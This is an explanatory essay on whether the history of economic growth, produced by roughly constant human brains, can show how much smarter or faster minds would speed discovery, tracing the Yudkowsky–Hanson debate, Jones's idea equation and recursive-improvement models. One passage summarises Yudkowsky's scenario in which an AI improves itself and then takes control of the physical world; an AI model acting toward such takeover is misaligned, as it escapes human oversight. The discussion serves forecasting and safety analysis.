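# Constant human brains and what past economic growth can show about the returns to intelligence

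## How growth sped up in the past, and what is meant by returns to intelligence

World economic output has grown since prehistory, and that growth has sped up at least twice, first after people began to farm and again after they industrialised. The human brain seems to have changed little over the same period, though how little is disputed. Forecasters of machine intelligence who want to know how smarter minds would change the pace of discovery have one long record to study, the history of economic growth. Human minds with roughly the same biology produced all of that growth. Whether the record can inform a forecast about minds that people enlarge, speed up or redesign depends on what it contains and on what a "better mind" means.

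### Three eras of growth

Economists measure the size of the world economy as gross world product, the value of all goods and services produced in a year. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of gross world product going back two million years, and found that three periods of roughly steady exponential growth described them well. He calls each period a growth mode. Within a mode, output keeps doubling at about the same interval until a faster mode takes over.

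Hanson tried two ways of combining the growth modes. One adds them, as if foragers, farmers and factories formed separate economies side by side. The other, which he prefers, uses a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula: (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the old economy and y the new one. When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A higher a makes the switch from old to new more abrupt, and a value near 0 makes it more gradual. In his best fit, a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour. For industry, a is only 0.094, which Hanson attributes to industry and farming helping each other, as better farming freed workers for factories and farms adopted factory technology.

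| Era | Doubling time of world output, CES fit | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

The estimates for industry differ so much because of that drawn-out transition. In the CES fit, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode only around 2020, so the economy Hanson observed was still midway between them and doubling about every 15 years. It was supposed to be approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, but it has not obviously done so. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives figures showing that world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. Fifteen years is therefore the safer number for the industrial era. Hanson uses it in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he rounds the doubling times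 of the other two eras to a quarter of a million years and 900 years.

At those rates, world output would have grown over a sixty-year lifetime by less than 0.02 percent in the foraging era, by just under 5 percent in the farming era, and sixteenfold in the industrial era. Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industrial economies about 60 times as fast as farming ones. Hanson extrapolates from this pattern to a still faster growth mode in the future.

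### How uncertain the early figures are

Hanson took most of his series for world production from the economic historian Brad DeLong, whose method appears in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint of work from 1998. Nobody recorded world production in 5000 BCE, so DeLong multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per head, which he based largely on Malthusian reasoning. In a Malthusian economy food limits the population, so a better way of growing wheat raises the population until income per head falls back to near subsistence. DeLong (2026) writes in *WEEK 2*, a page of notes for a graduate course, that technology in the farming age led to "more people, not good and not better lives". Before about 1800, then, output grew mostly because population did. Roodman's starting value for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times a subsistence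 income of $400 a year, or $1.6 billion.

Both factors in the multiplication are shaky. To estimate ancient incomes, DeLong took the relation between population growth and income per head from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War and projected it backwards. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that people were escaping the Malthusian condition during those years, so the relation may not hold for people still in it. He also compares the results with estimates that the economic historian Angus Maddison published later. Maddison estimates that world income per head fell from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas DeLong's method gives a rise from $404 to $494.

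Roodman cites error ranges for population of ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because their compilers largely copied and adjusted one another's figures. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that scholars have only a rough idea of most populations before 1500, and that considerable error remains until modern censuses.

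The data are weakest for the foraging era. Roodman doubts both of the population estimates Hanson used for the time before 10,000 BCE, which were about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. Geneticists inferred the earlier figure from the breeding population that living people descend from, and more humans than that may have been alive. The later figure seems to be an arithmetic error, since the inputs behind it (34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people each) give 9.65 million. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that scholars often estimate forager populations by multiplying inhabited area by an assumed density, so the slow growth it describes may reflect little more than migration into empty land. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

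The estimated growth rate before farming depends heavily on the starting point. If the population grew from 10,000 people two million years ago to 4 million in 10,000 BCE, it doubled a little under nine times, or about once every 230,000 years. DeLong's course notes start instead with 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago, which implies a doubling roughly every 7,300 years to reach the same 4 million. The two starting figures may not count the same population, but the doubling times differ thirtyfold, and curve-fitting cannot resolve that difference. Even at the faster pace, doubling took eight times as long as it did under farming. The evidence that growth sped up therefore looks secure, but the estimate that it sped up by a factor of 250 does not.

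It is also not settled that growth came in steps. Roodman fits a single curve on which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. On a suitably stretched graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from that curve. But his model underpredicts nineteenth-century output, which was above the 90th percentile of its predictions from earlier history three times in a row.

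### Where the growth came from

Economists first explain rising output by growth in its inputs. These are proximate sources, since each needs explaining in turn. The simplest is population. The few million foragers of 10,000 BCE gave way to some 200 million farmers, and more farmers work more land. Capital means things, such as office blocks, that people build to produce other things. Knowledge includes how to raise sheep or print a book. Institutions are lasting arrangements through which people cooperate, such as scientific journals. Hanson notes that the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. He tentatively suggests that networks of specialists who exchange findings may be what distinguished the industrial mode.

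Knowledge differs from labour, land and tools because any number of people can use it at once. A plough works one field at a time, but many farmers can use the same method of ploughing. If doubling the workers, land and tools doubles output when knowledge stays the same, then doubling them while knowledge also improves more than doubles output. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses this to explain why growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years. Higher output supported more people and more capital, the larger population had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. This feedback loop weakened when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer.

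All of this involves people's thinking, which can improve through changes in brain hardware (the biologically given size, speed and wiring of the brain) or through learning. Someone who masters calculus thinks better about motion with the same hardware as before. Writing and schooling also count as learning, however much they improve a person's thinking.

Thinking can then grow in four ways:

- **More minds.** A larger population supplies them. So would copying: Hanson imagines a scanned human brain running on a computer, where the first machine costs billions of dollars and the millionth copy perhaps thousands.
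- **Faster minds.** The same thoughts take less time. Ten people can divide up a survey of ten villages, but they cannot divide up a proof in which each step depends on the one before, whereas a mind at ten times the speed finishes either job sooner.
- **Larger minds.** More brain, or more computing power, works on a problem at once. Evolution took this route slowly. By Hanson's reckoning the largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years.
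- **Better-designed minds.** The amount of hardware stays the same and its organisation improves, as when a programmer replaces a slow search method with a clever one.

The number of human minds has increased enormously over history. On the usual view, individual brains have barely changed in speed, size or design, so history provides almost no evidence about the effects of such changes.

### An equation for ideas

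Charles Jones, an economist of growth, introduced a standard equation for the growth of knowledge in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it in this form:

rate of progress = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

This is an idea production function. A is the existing stock of knowledge or technology, and the rate of progress is how much A grows in a year. L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers working at the same time make less than twice the progress if they repeat one another's work or struggle to coordinate. The exponent β (beta), which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

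With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Because β is 1, the exponent on A is zero, so a given number of researchers adds the same amount of knowledge every year, however much already exists. If the stock of knowledge is 100 units and researchers add 2 units a year, it grows by 2%. Once the stock reaches 200, adding 2 units is only 1% growth. Restoring 2% growth takes 4 units a year, which requires four times as many researchers because of duplication.

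More generally, knowledge grows at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers grows β/λ times as fast as knowledge does, which here means twice as fast. Jones therefore attributed the long exponential rise in technology to an exponential rise in population. If L and δ stay fixed, the equation does not produce even exponential growth.

More minds raise L, while larger, better-designed or faster minds raise δ, the output of each researcher. A modeller could instead treat a mind at double speed as two researchers who never duplicate each other's work. The returns to intelligence are the extra output, above all the extra discovery, that an improvement in a mind yields. They would be small if a brain one tenth larger raised δ by 1%, and huge if it doubled δ. Better schools and instruments can also raise δ, so a historical rise in research productivity is not by itself evidence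 of better brains.

### Minds that build minds

In Jones's equation, research adds to the stock of knowledge but does not improve the researchers' brains. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good considered a case in which research could improve the researchers. He argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, "could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now means self-sustaining, accelerating improvement in machine intelligence, driven by machines that improve machines.

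Good thought the conclusion unquestionable. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats it as a quantitative question about the return on cognitive reinvestment, which means using the output of thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds that then do more of the thinking. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies away if this number is below one and grows if it is even slightly above one. In the first man-made chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, the number was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Improvements to a mind might likewise lead to ever smaller further improvements and eventually stop, or they might lead to larger ones.

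Past growth involved plenty of reinvestment in children, tools, schools and laboratories. But Yudkowsky points out that nobody could use the gains from agriculture, science and computers to make brains bigger or neurons faster. If human brains stayed the same throughout, it is unclear what the growth record can show about the effects of changing them.

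## The argument that growth history cannot measure the returns to better minds

The fixed-brain argument holds that growth history cannot measure the returns to better minds, because individual minds did not change while the growth took place. Yudkowsky has made versions of this argument since 1998 and has drawn two easily confused conclusions from it. The first is that forecasters can learn nothing from past growth about how much more a better mind would discover. The second is that growth will rise far above its past course once minds can improve themselves. If brains did stay constant, the first conclusion largely holds, but the second needs other support.

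### The exchange of 1998

The argument began on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of advanced-technology enthusiasts. One member, Max More, expected machines to reach human intelligence some day but doubted that they would go straight on to become drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, answered that a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code, would differ in kind from a brain, and that "you can't draw conclusions from one system to the other." Human genes set up a learning process, which tunes itself and then wires the brain along inherited lines, but no later step redesigns the process that began the sequence.

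The next day, Hanson (1998) asked what Yudkowsky based his conclusions on, if not other cases in which intelligence had grown. He pointed out that people had been improving themselves for a very long time, and said this experience seemed highly relevant. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that in human history evolution improves people, whereas a seed AI improves itself. Even if people took control of their own genes, they would be improving themselves indirectly, and he expected that process to behave quite differently from a mind that works on itself directly, of which nature contains no example.

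Nine days later Hanson listed some growth processes, including the evolution of the biosphere, world economic growth, scientific progress and advances in computer hardware, and asked which Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. "None, of course," Yudkowsky answered. He called reasoning by analogy worthless whichever side used it. He also called it specious to argue for a singularity from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

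Yudkowsky had broken that rule himself in his earlier reply, where he cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, and the way writing and printing sped up events, as reasons to expect sharp jumps. If every analogy fails, history can support neither a forecast of explosive growth nor one of slow growth. Yudkowsky accepted this. He based his forecast instead on technical claims about software and nanotechnology, which Hanson could not check against any past case.

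### The protected level

By 2008 Yudkowsky had turned the point about A, B and C into a general account of how good designs come about. He uses the term "optimisation process" for any process that finds rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones, such as natural selection or human thought. In both, the products accumulate while the search process stays much the same. A cat's anatomy is immensely more complicated than the cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it, but cats do nothing to improve natural selection. A few products of evolution did change the process, such as sex, which changed how genes combine. Biologists use these changes to divide up the history of life.

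Human invention follows the same pattern. One discovery leads to the next, but the brain that makes them stays the same, much as running a program does not change the interpreter (the program that carries out its instructions). Yudkowsky calls this the protected level, the part of a problem-solving process that produces the results but is not changed by them. He grants that writing and the scientific method do improve people's thinking, and that they were powerful enough to structure human history, but he thinks they change little of how the brain itself works. For example, the first person to state Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, did not start reasoning by it as a result.

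A program that rewrote itself would still depend on things it could not change, at first its machine code and ultimately the laws of physics. But these do none of the searching, and every part that did could be improved.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who extrapolate growth should plot products against the amount of search that went into them, rather than against time. As long as brains stay the same, one year of a person's thinking is much like another, so time is a fair substitute for search. Once the products improve the searcher, a late year contains more search than an early one, and the two graphs no longer have the same shape. He calls this folding the curve in on itself and thinks it allows qualitative predictions at best.

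Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (December 2008) illustrates folding with compound interest. Someone who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and spends the interest receives $5,000 every year, so the total received rises in a straight line. If she instead reinvests four fifths of the interest in the same bonds, her holding grows by 4 percent a year and doubles in about 18 years. But where returns are poor enough, the folded process runs slower than the original or stalls.

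The comparison with an investor who always spent her interest understates the forecaster's problem. Her accounts still show the interest rate, so a forecaster can work out what reinvestment would have earned. Growth history does not contain the corresponding rate for minds.

### Extrapolating across a change of causes

Before the two debated the subject on a blog in late 2008, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves, which had never occurred to Yudkowsky. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains why he thinks this test is unsuitable, based on how much a forecaster knows about causes. Engineers can plot a moon rocket's course before anyone has launched one because they can predict each part of the problem precisely. Yudkowsky calls this the strong inside view.

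When people cannot do that but know of similar cases, they often do better with the outside view, which means forecasting from how those cases turned out without modelling the causes of the present one. For example, people who try to work out when they will finish their Christmas shopping are usually too optimistic, and their forecasts would be more accurate if they recalled when they finished last year.

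Yudkowsky thinks that neither method works when the causes themselves have changed. He therefore uses the weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the reasons strongly favor one side. On that basis he says that progress should speed up when faster minds do the research, but he won't say by how much, or that growth would still be exponential.

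Whether a trend is safe to extend then depends on what has to stay the same underneath it. In 2008 Yudkowsky would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015, since much the same engineers would be doing the work. He objected to extending it past the arrival of machines far more intelligent than the engineers. Yudkowsky recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer first matched a human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion, all on one steady trend. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. For that to work out, chips would have to become harder to improve at just the rate at which their designers became more capable. (Yudkowsky adds that this was an answer on the spot, and that Kurzweil may have changed his mind since.)

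An extreme case shows why the chart is odd. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and the time from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. It is hard to believe that a community of such minds would need another 18 months to design the next chip.

A past statistical pattern may break when the causes that produced it change. Economists call this general problem the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, Robert Lucas examined the Phillips curve, a trade-off between unemployment and inflation that economists had observed while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed stopped doing so to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. The old pattern had been real, but it depended on expectations that the new policy changed. Lucas proposed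 modeling underlying factors, such as preferences, technology and limits on resources, which should stay the same when policy changes.

In Yudkowsky's application of the Lucas critique, the growth curve corresponds to the Phillips curve, and the improvement of minds corresponds to the change of policy. A forecaster would need relationships that still hold as minds become faster, larger and better designed. The critique does not supply those relationships or show in which direction the old pattern will break. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's replacements were abstractions that nobody had tested. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky also concedes that he could hardly think of a historical case in which rough causal reasoning and plain extrapolation had disagreed, so he had no record of which one tends to be right.

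Yudkowsky has a better complaint, that people who use the outside view cannot agree on which cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law. Hanson chose earlier jumps in growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. A commenter on Yudkowsky's forum chose prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) calls this "reference class tennis". He had told Hanson earlier, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), that the method needs cases nearly as alike as repeated draws from one distribution, and that AI has none. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing set no such condition. People also disagree about causes, but Yudkowsky answers that he has some idea how to check a causal model against evidence, whereas he does not know how to settle a disagreement between people who have picked different precedents.

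### Three scenarios for minds that improve minds

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky sets out three positions on cognitive reinvestment. He uses k, the physicists' symbol for the multiplication number in the Chicago reactor, to represent how much further improvement each improvement to a mind makes possible.

**With k below one, there is an "intelligence fizzle".** On many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing as the step before. A program that spends w units of work on improving itself might then gain only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting the gain raises it to 6.915, and reinvesting again leaves it at 6.915 to three decimal places. In this scenario, engineers can build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but it does less interesting work than he did because the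 easy discoveries have already been made. A million copies achieve only a little more than one. People remain cheaper to employ, and chip-makers stop building new factories because faster chips accomplish so little.

If k is slightly above one, each round of discovery leads to slightly more than one further round, and the result is "intelligence combustion". World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades, which is what one would expect in this case. Supporters see no reason for that to change when some of the researchers are AIs. They argue that a single AI would add very little to an economy of seven billion people, so growth would speed up gradually as machines took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed the description.

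If k is far above one, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky applies the fixed-brain argument directly to this case. An AI could use the gains from its thinking to improve its own mind, which the people behind past growth could not do, so its growth should rise sharply above the human curve.

The speed of the loop matters as well as k. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in the Chicago reactor came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. Because the reaction depended on them, it doubled only every two minutes. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory would likewise improve more slowly. One that can rewrite its software or rent more computers does not have to wait, and this is the case Yudkowsky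 has in mind.

He offers the reactor only as an illustration, but it also shows how extrapolation can go wrong. As the crew drew out a control rod in stages, the neutron level rose and levelled off after each pull. Someone with only the graph would have expected it to level off again after the last pull. Enrico Fermi, who understood what the neutrons were doing, announced beforehand that this time it would keep climbing.

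Of the other two scenarios, the fixed-brain argument weakens the case for combustion but not the case for a fizzle. The case for combustion takes its estimate of k, just above one, from economic growth produced by people who could not improve their own brains. The case for a fizzle rests on the difficulty of searching through enormous numbers of possibilities, so it does not depend on economic history. Yudkowsky answers it with the evolution of human intelligence, where he sees no sign that each gain took several times as long as the last.

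### More, faster, larger or better-designed minds

Hanson had pictured machine intelligence mainly as an economy of copied human minds. Yudkowsky thought that this left out the most important possibilities. Given a fixed amount of computing power, he expects the returns to rank as follows:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

"Quality" here means better design. He places speed above quantity partly because extra people cannot divide work that has to be done in sequence. A fast processor can also replace several slow ones by doing their jobs in turn, but the reverse is not always possible.

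Yudkowsky's argument about brain size is similar. If an engineer splits one processor into ten parts that can exchange little information, the parts together do no better than the original on any problem and much worse on many. He therefore doubts that having ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth as large would be a net gain. He also expects that quadrupling researchers' brain size would help much more than quadrupling their number. In a footnote, he admits to "considerable handwaving".

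Yudkowsky uses chess programs to illustrate the value of design. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor running at 2.4 billion. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead should win about 95 percent of the points in a match, and Deep Rybka 3 had that lead with about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky thinks even this understates the value of design, since no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual work.

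This evidence comes from computer science, everyday experience of projects and comparisons between species. None of it comes from growth history, as one would expect from the fixed-brain argument. It supports an order of returns but not their amounts, and chess is a narrow task with a clear score. The order still matters for forecasts. Hanson expected an economy that doubled every month to every year. Yudkowsky argues that any estimate based only on the number of minds will be too low, because accounting for speed, size and design would raise it. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible.

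### The argument as a statistical point

Yudkowsky gives no equation for the claim that history cannot measure the returns to better minds. The one below is not his. It adds a single term, q^γ, to Jones's idea production function:

rate of progress = δ · q^γ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here q is the quality of the individual mind, covering its speed, size and design, and γ (gamma) is the return to improving it. If γ is 0, better minds make no additional discoveries. If γ is 1, doubling q doubles the rate of progress.

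If q is 1 for the human mind of the past, the new term equals 1 in every year on record, whatever γ is, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The equation therefore fits history equally well with a γ of 0.1 or 5. But a mind with a q of 2 would make progress 7 percent faster in the first case and 32 times as fast in the second. In statistical terms, the data do not identify γ. Similarly, a farmer who has spread the same amount of fertiliser on every field for forty years cannot tell from the harvests what twice the amount would do.

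The number of researchers, L, changed enormously, so the past does contain information about λ, even if other changes obscure it. If q drifted a little over the centuries, history would also contain a little information about γ, but a statistician would have to separate the effects of that drift from those of the simultaneous growth in population, tools and schooling.

Part of γ, the effect of pure speed, can be worked out from a thought experiment without any growth data. If every researcher, instrument and machine ran twice as fast, they would do a year's work in six months, so progress per calendar year would double. The exponent for pure speed is therefore 1, provided that nobody has to wait for anything slower. Progress grows with the number of researchers raised to the power λ, which is at most 1, so this is also a reason to rank speed above quantity.

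This shortcut does not work for size or design. For design, it is not even clear what "twice as good" would mean. In Ord's chess example, the usual Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same improvement in chess programs looks linear in ratings and exponential in strength. A value for γ therefore means little without a chosen scale for q.

Many recent models of AI research avoid the problem by leaving out quality. They assume an AI that does research as well as a person and needs less and less computing power to run, so the same computers supply more and more labour. In the equation above, L rises and q stays at 1. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Researchers can estimate λ and β for such a model from past data, but the model cannot show what smarter researchers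 would add.

### From a silent record to a forecast of faster growth

The weak conclusion is that growth history provides no evidence about γ, which follows from the equation if q never varied. Three centuries of fairly steady growth are therefore not proof that better minds would make little difference, or that they would make a huge one.

The strong conclusion is that growth with improvable minds will lie well above past curves. Constant brains do not imply it, because γ could be close to zero and the record would look the same. To get from constant brains to faster growth, one needs at least these premises:

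- Better minds discover a good deal more. That is, γ is well above zero over the range of minds that people or machines can build.
- Improving minds is affordable and remains so. The next improvement must not become harder faster than the improved minds become better at finding it.
- There is enough room above the human level for many rounds of improvement.
- Experiments, factories, energy and whatever else research depends on do not hold the pace down to the old rate.

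(Growth could also rise above past curves because machines supplied vastly more minds of ordinary quality, as in Hanson's economy of copies. That would be a speed-up without any return to better minds.)

Yudkowsky's best evidence supports the premise that there is room for minds better than ours. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation in the brain gives off around a million times the minimum heat physics allows. He concludes that thought could run at least a million times faster without exotic hardware. He also thinks experimental psychology shows that human mental processes are far from the best possible, and notes that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. But physical limits show how far improvement could go, and are only weak evidence of how many resources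 each step would take.

He supports the premise about the difficulty of improving minds by arguing that nobody has given a reason why it should suddenly become much harder just above the human level, which matters to people but is not an obvious landmark among possible designs. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a sharp jump in difficulty at that point, but a weaker one to someone who thinks improvement gets steadily harder all the way up.

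Yudkowsky's own scenario goes beyond the strong conclusion. In it, an AI does better computer science than the people who built it and finds large gains in the computing power it already has or can quickly rent. It keeps reinvesting those gains until it has a huge advantage over humans in solving problems, then uses that advantage to take control of the physical world. Someone could accept everything he says about constant brains and reject any one of these steps.

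### Moore's law with the researchers inside the computers

A simple example shows how much depends on the extra premises. It is older than Yudkowsky's writings: Ord describes a version published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every 18 months, and that the researchers responsible are themselves programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of their work take 9 months by the calendar, and the 18 months after that take 4.5. The total is

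18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months,

by which time the model has computing speed going to infinity.

The researchers in this version wait for a full doubling before they move to faster machines. If they benefit from each small improvement at once, the total is shorter. Let y be the months of thinking they have done and t the months on the calendar. Computing speed is then 2^(y/18), which is also the rate at which y grows:

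dy/dt = 2^(y/18)

The time to reach infinity is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 26 months.

The argument depends on whether the 18 months measure calendar time or researchers' time. Human brains run at a constant speed, so the two have always passed together. *Sustained Strong Recursion* points out that the data on chips therefore fit two hypotheses equally well: that progress depends on the calendar, and that it depends on time spent thinking, experimenting and building. We have good reason to prefer the second, but it comes from knowing how engineers make chips, since the curve would look the same either way. This is the same problem as with γ, except that here only speed is in question.

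One might object that engineers already design chips on computers, so the past record includes the feedback. Yudkowsky suggests asking how much the 18-month doubling time would change if Intel's engineers had computers ten years out of date, or ten years ahead of their time. He guessed that it would become 17 or 19 months. A commenter replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old hardware. Yudkowsky thought that clusters of old machines could do it at a tolerable cost, though perhaps not if the engineers were simulating the physics of new kinds of chip. But if the researchers themselves ran on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make them 64 times faster. A technical obstacle that would have stopped progress for ten years would then stop it for less than two months.

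The example so far assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead needs f times as much research as the one before, it takes f/2 times as long, because the researchers' speed still doubles each time. When f is below 2, the total time is 36/(2 − f) months.

| Research needed for each doubling, as a multiple of the last (f) | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Total time |
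|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 36 months |
| 1.5 | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 72 months |
| 1.9 | 18, 17.1, 16.2, 15.4 | 30 years |
| 2 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | no limit |
| 2.5 | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | no limit |

The steps shrink only if f is below 2. If f is exactly 2, the researchers' gains in speed are just enough to keep Moore's law at its old pace, which is what Kurzweil's chart requires. If f is above 2, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

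Yudkowsky argues that if f were high, chips would have become so much harder to improve that human engineers working at constant speed should not have managed exponential progress. This holds only if the total amount of research stayed about the same, and Ord notes that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital. If research effort had doubled every time computing speed did, an f of 2 would fit the smooth historical curve perfectly, so the steady 18-month doubling time alone cannot distinguish between the rows in the table. Yudkowsky does mention in his report that Intel's investment doubled more slowly than its chips' computing power, which would put f below 2.

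The model also leaves out everything that does not speed up along with thought. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky has to assume that the researchers have fast robots and sensors, that their customers and investors live on the same chips, and that physical limits are still far away. He says none of this will happen. He also calls merely faster minds the less interesting case, since it does not show what smarter minds could do.

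Adding just the time needed to build factories changes the result a great deal. Suppose that 12 of the first 18 months go to research and the other 6 to building a plant, and that faster thinking does not shorten the building time. With f at 1, the doublings take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and then get ever closer to 6. Computing speed no longer goes to infinity at a fixed date. It ends up doubling about every 6 months instead of every 18, which is much faster than before but still ordinary exponential growth. Ord proves the general rule that if each trip round the loop takes some minimum time, growth of this kind cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each trip.

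## Why Robin Hanson extrapolates from past growth all the same

Hanson expects growth to speed up enormously once machines can do most human work, so he and Yudkowsky agree that future change may be very fast. They disagree about what a forecaster can use as evidence. Hanson distrusts theories that nobody has tested on known cases, and he thinks a few earlier jumps in the growth rate are better than no evidence. For his forecast, he assumes only that the next jump will be about as large as the earlier ones, whether or not brains changed during them.

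### From past jumps to a forecast

Hanson first divides the doubling time of each growth mode by that of the next one, to find how much each transition sped up growth. He then assumes that the next speed-up will match one of the earlier ones, and divides the doubling time of the industrial mode by each factor in turn. Using 6.3 years, the figure from the CES curve he prefers, Hanson gets three estimates:

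| Transition | Speed-up | Next doubling time if the next speed-up is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains to foraging | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Foraging to farming | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | about 145 times | 2.3 weeks |

The first row mixes two kinds of growth, because there was no economy to measure before there were people. Hanson used the size of the largest animal brain instead, which he admits is not directly comparable with output. Without that row, the forecast is based on only two transitions.

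The result also depends on the choice of curve. When Hanson adds the growth modes together, he needs an extra one between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he finds hard to interpret. This extra mode splits the last transition into two smaller ones, and the estimates for the next doubling time become 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Both curves have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit the 54 data points almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent, but only the curve that adds the modes gives an estimate as long as four years.

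Hanson's published figures have varied accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a next doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he gave a week to a month, based on past speed-ups of 60 and 250 times. But the article also states that output now doubles every 15 years, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives three months and three weeks. The range of roughly a week to a month requires starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the economy has not reached.

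The uncertainty about how fast forager populations grew matters even more. If they doubled every 7,300 years, as DeLong's course notes imply, instead of every 224,000, the arrival of humans sped up growth about 4,700 times and farming sped it up only 8 times. The same calculation would then put the next doubling time between 12 hours and nine months.

Hanson estimates the date of the next transition in a similar way, by counting doublings. In 2008 he counted nine in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which would make a new growth mode overdue. If the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans, the next mode would arrive by about 2075. If the transition were as gradual as the industrial one, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first visible change, and might have grown a million-fold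 two years after that.

To check the method, Hanson fitted both curves to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for 2000 with what happened. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth in output, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES curve predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the changeover to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years estimated from the full data, and Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. That agreement is weak support, however, because both numbers estimate a rate nobody has yet observed.

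Hanson did not claim much certainty. When Yudkowsky asked in November 2008 how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, he put the chance of failure at between a quarter and a half. He also complained about the opening of his magazine article, in which he "expects" a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In his last draft, he had written that a change "may" come and might be as dramatic as those two.

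Hanson tentatively suggests that new growth modes appear because some ways of growing are impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, much as a city can support specialists that a village cannot. This would explain why a faster mode arrives after a certain amount of growth. It does not explain why each mode should be 150 or 250 times as fast as the last, and his forecast depends on that pattern.

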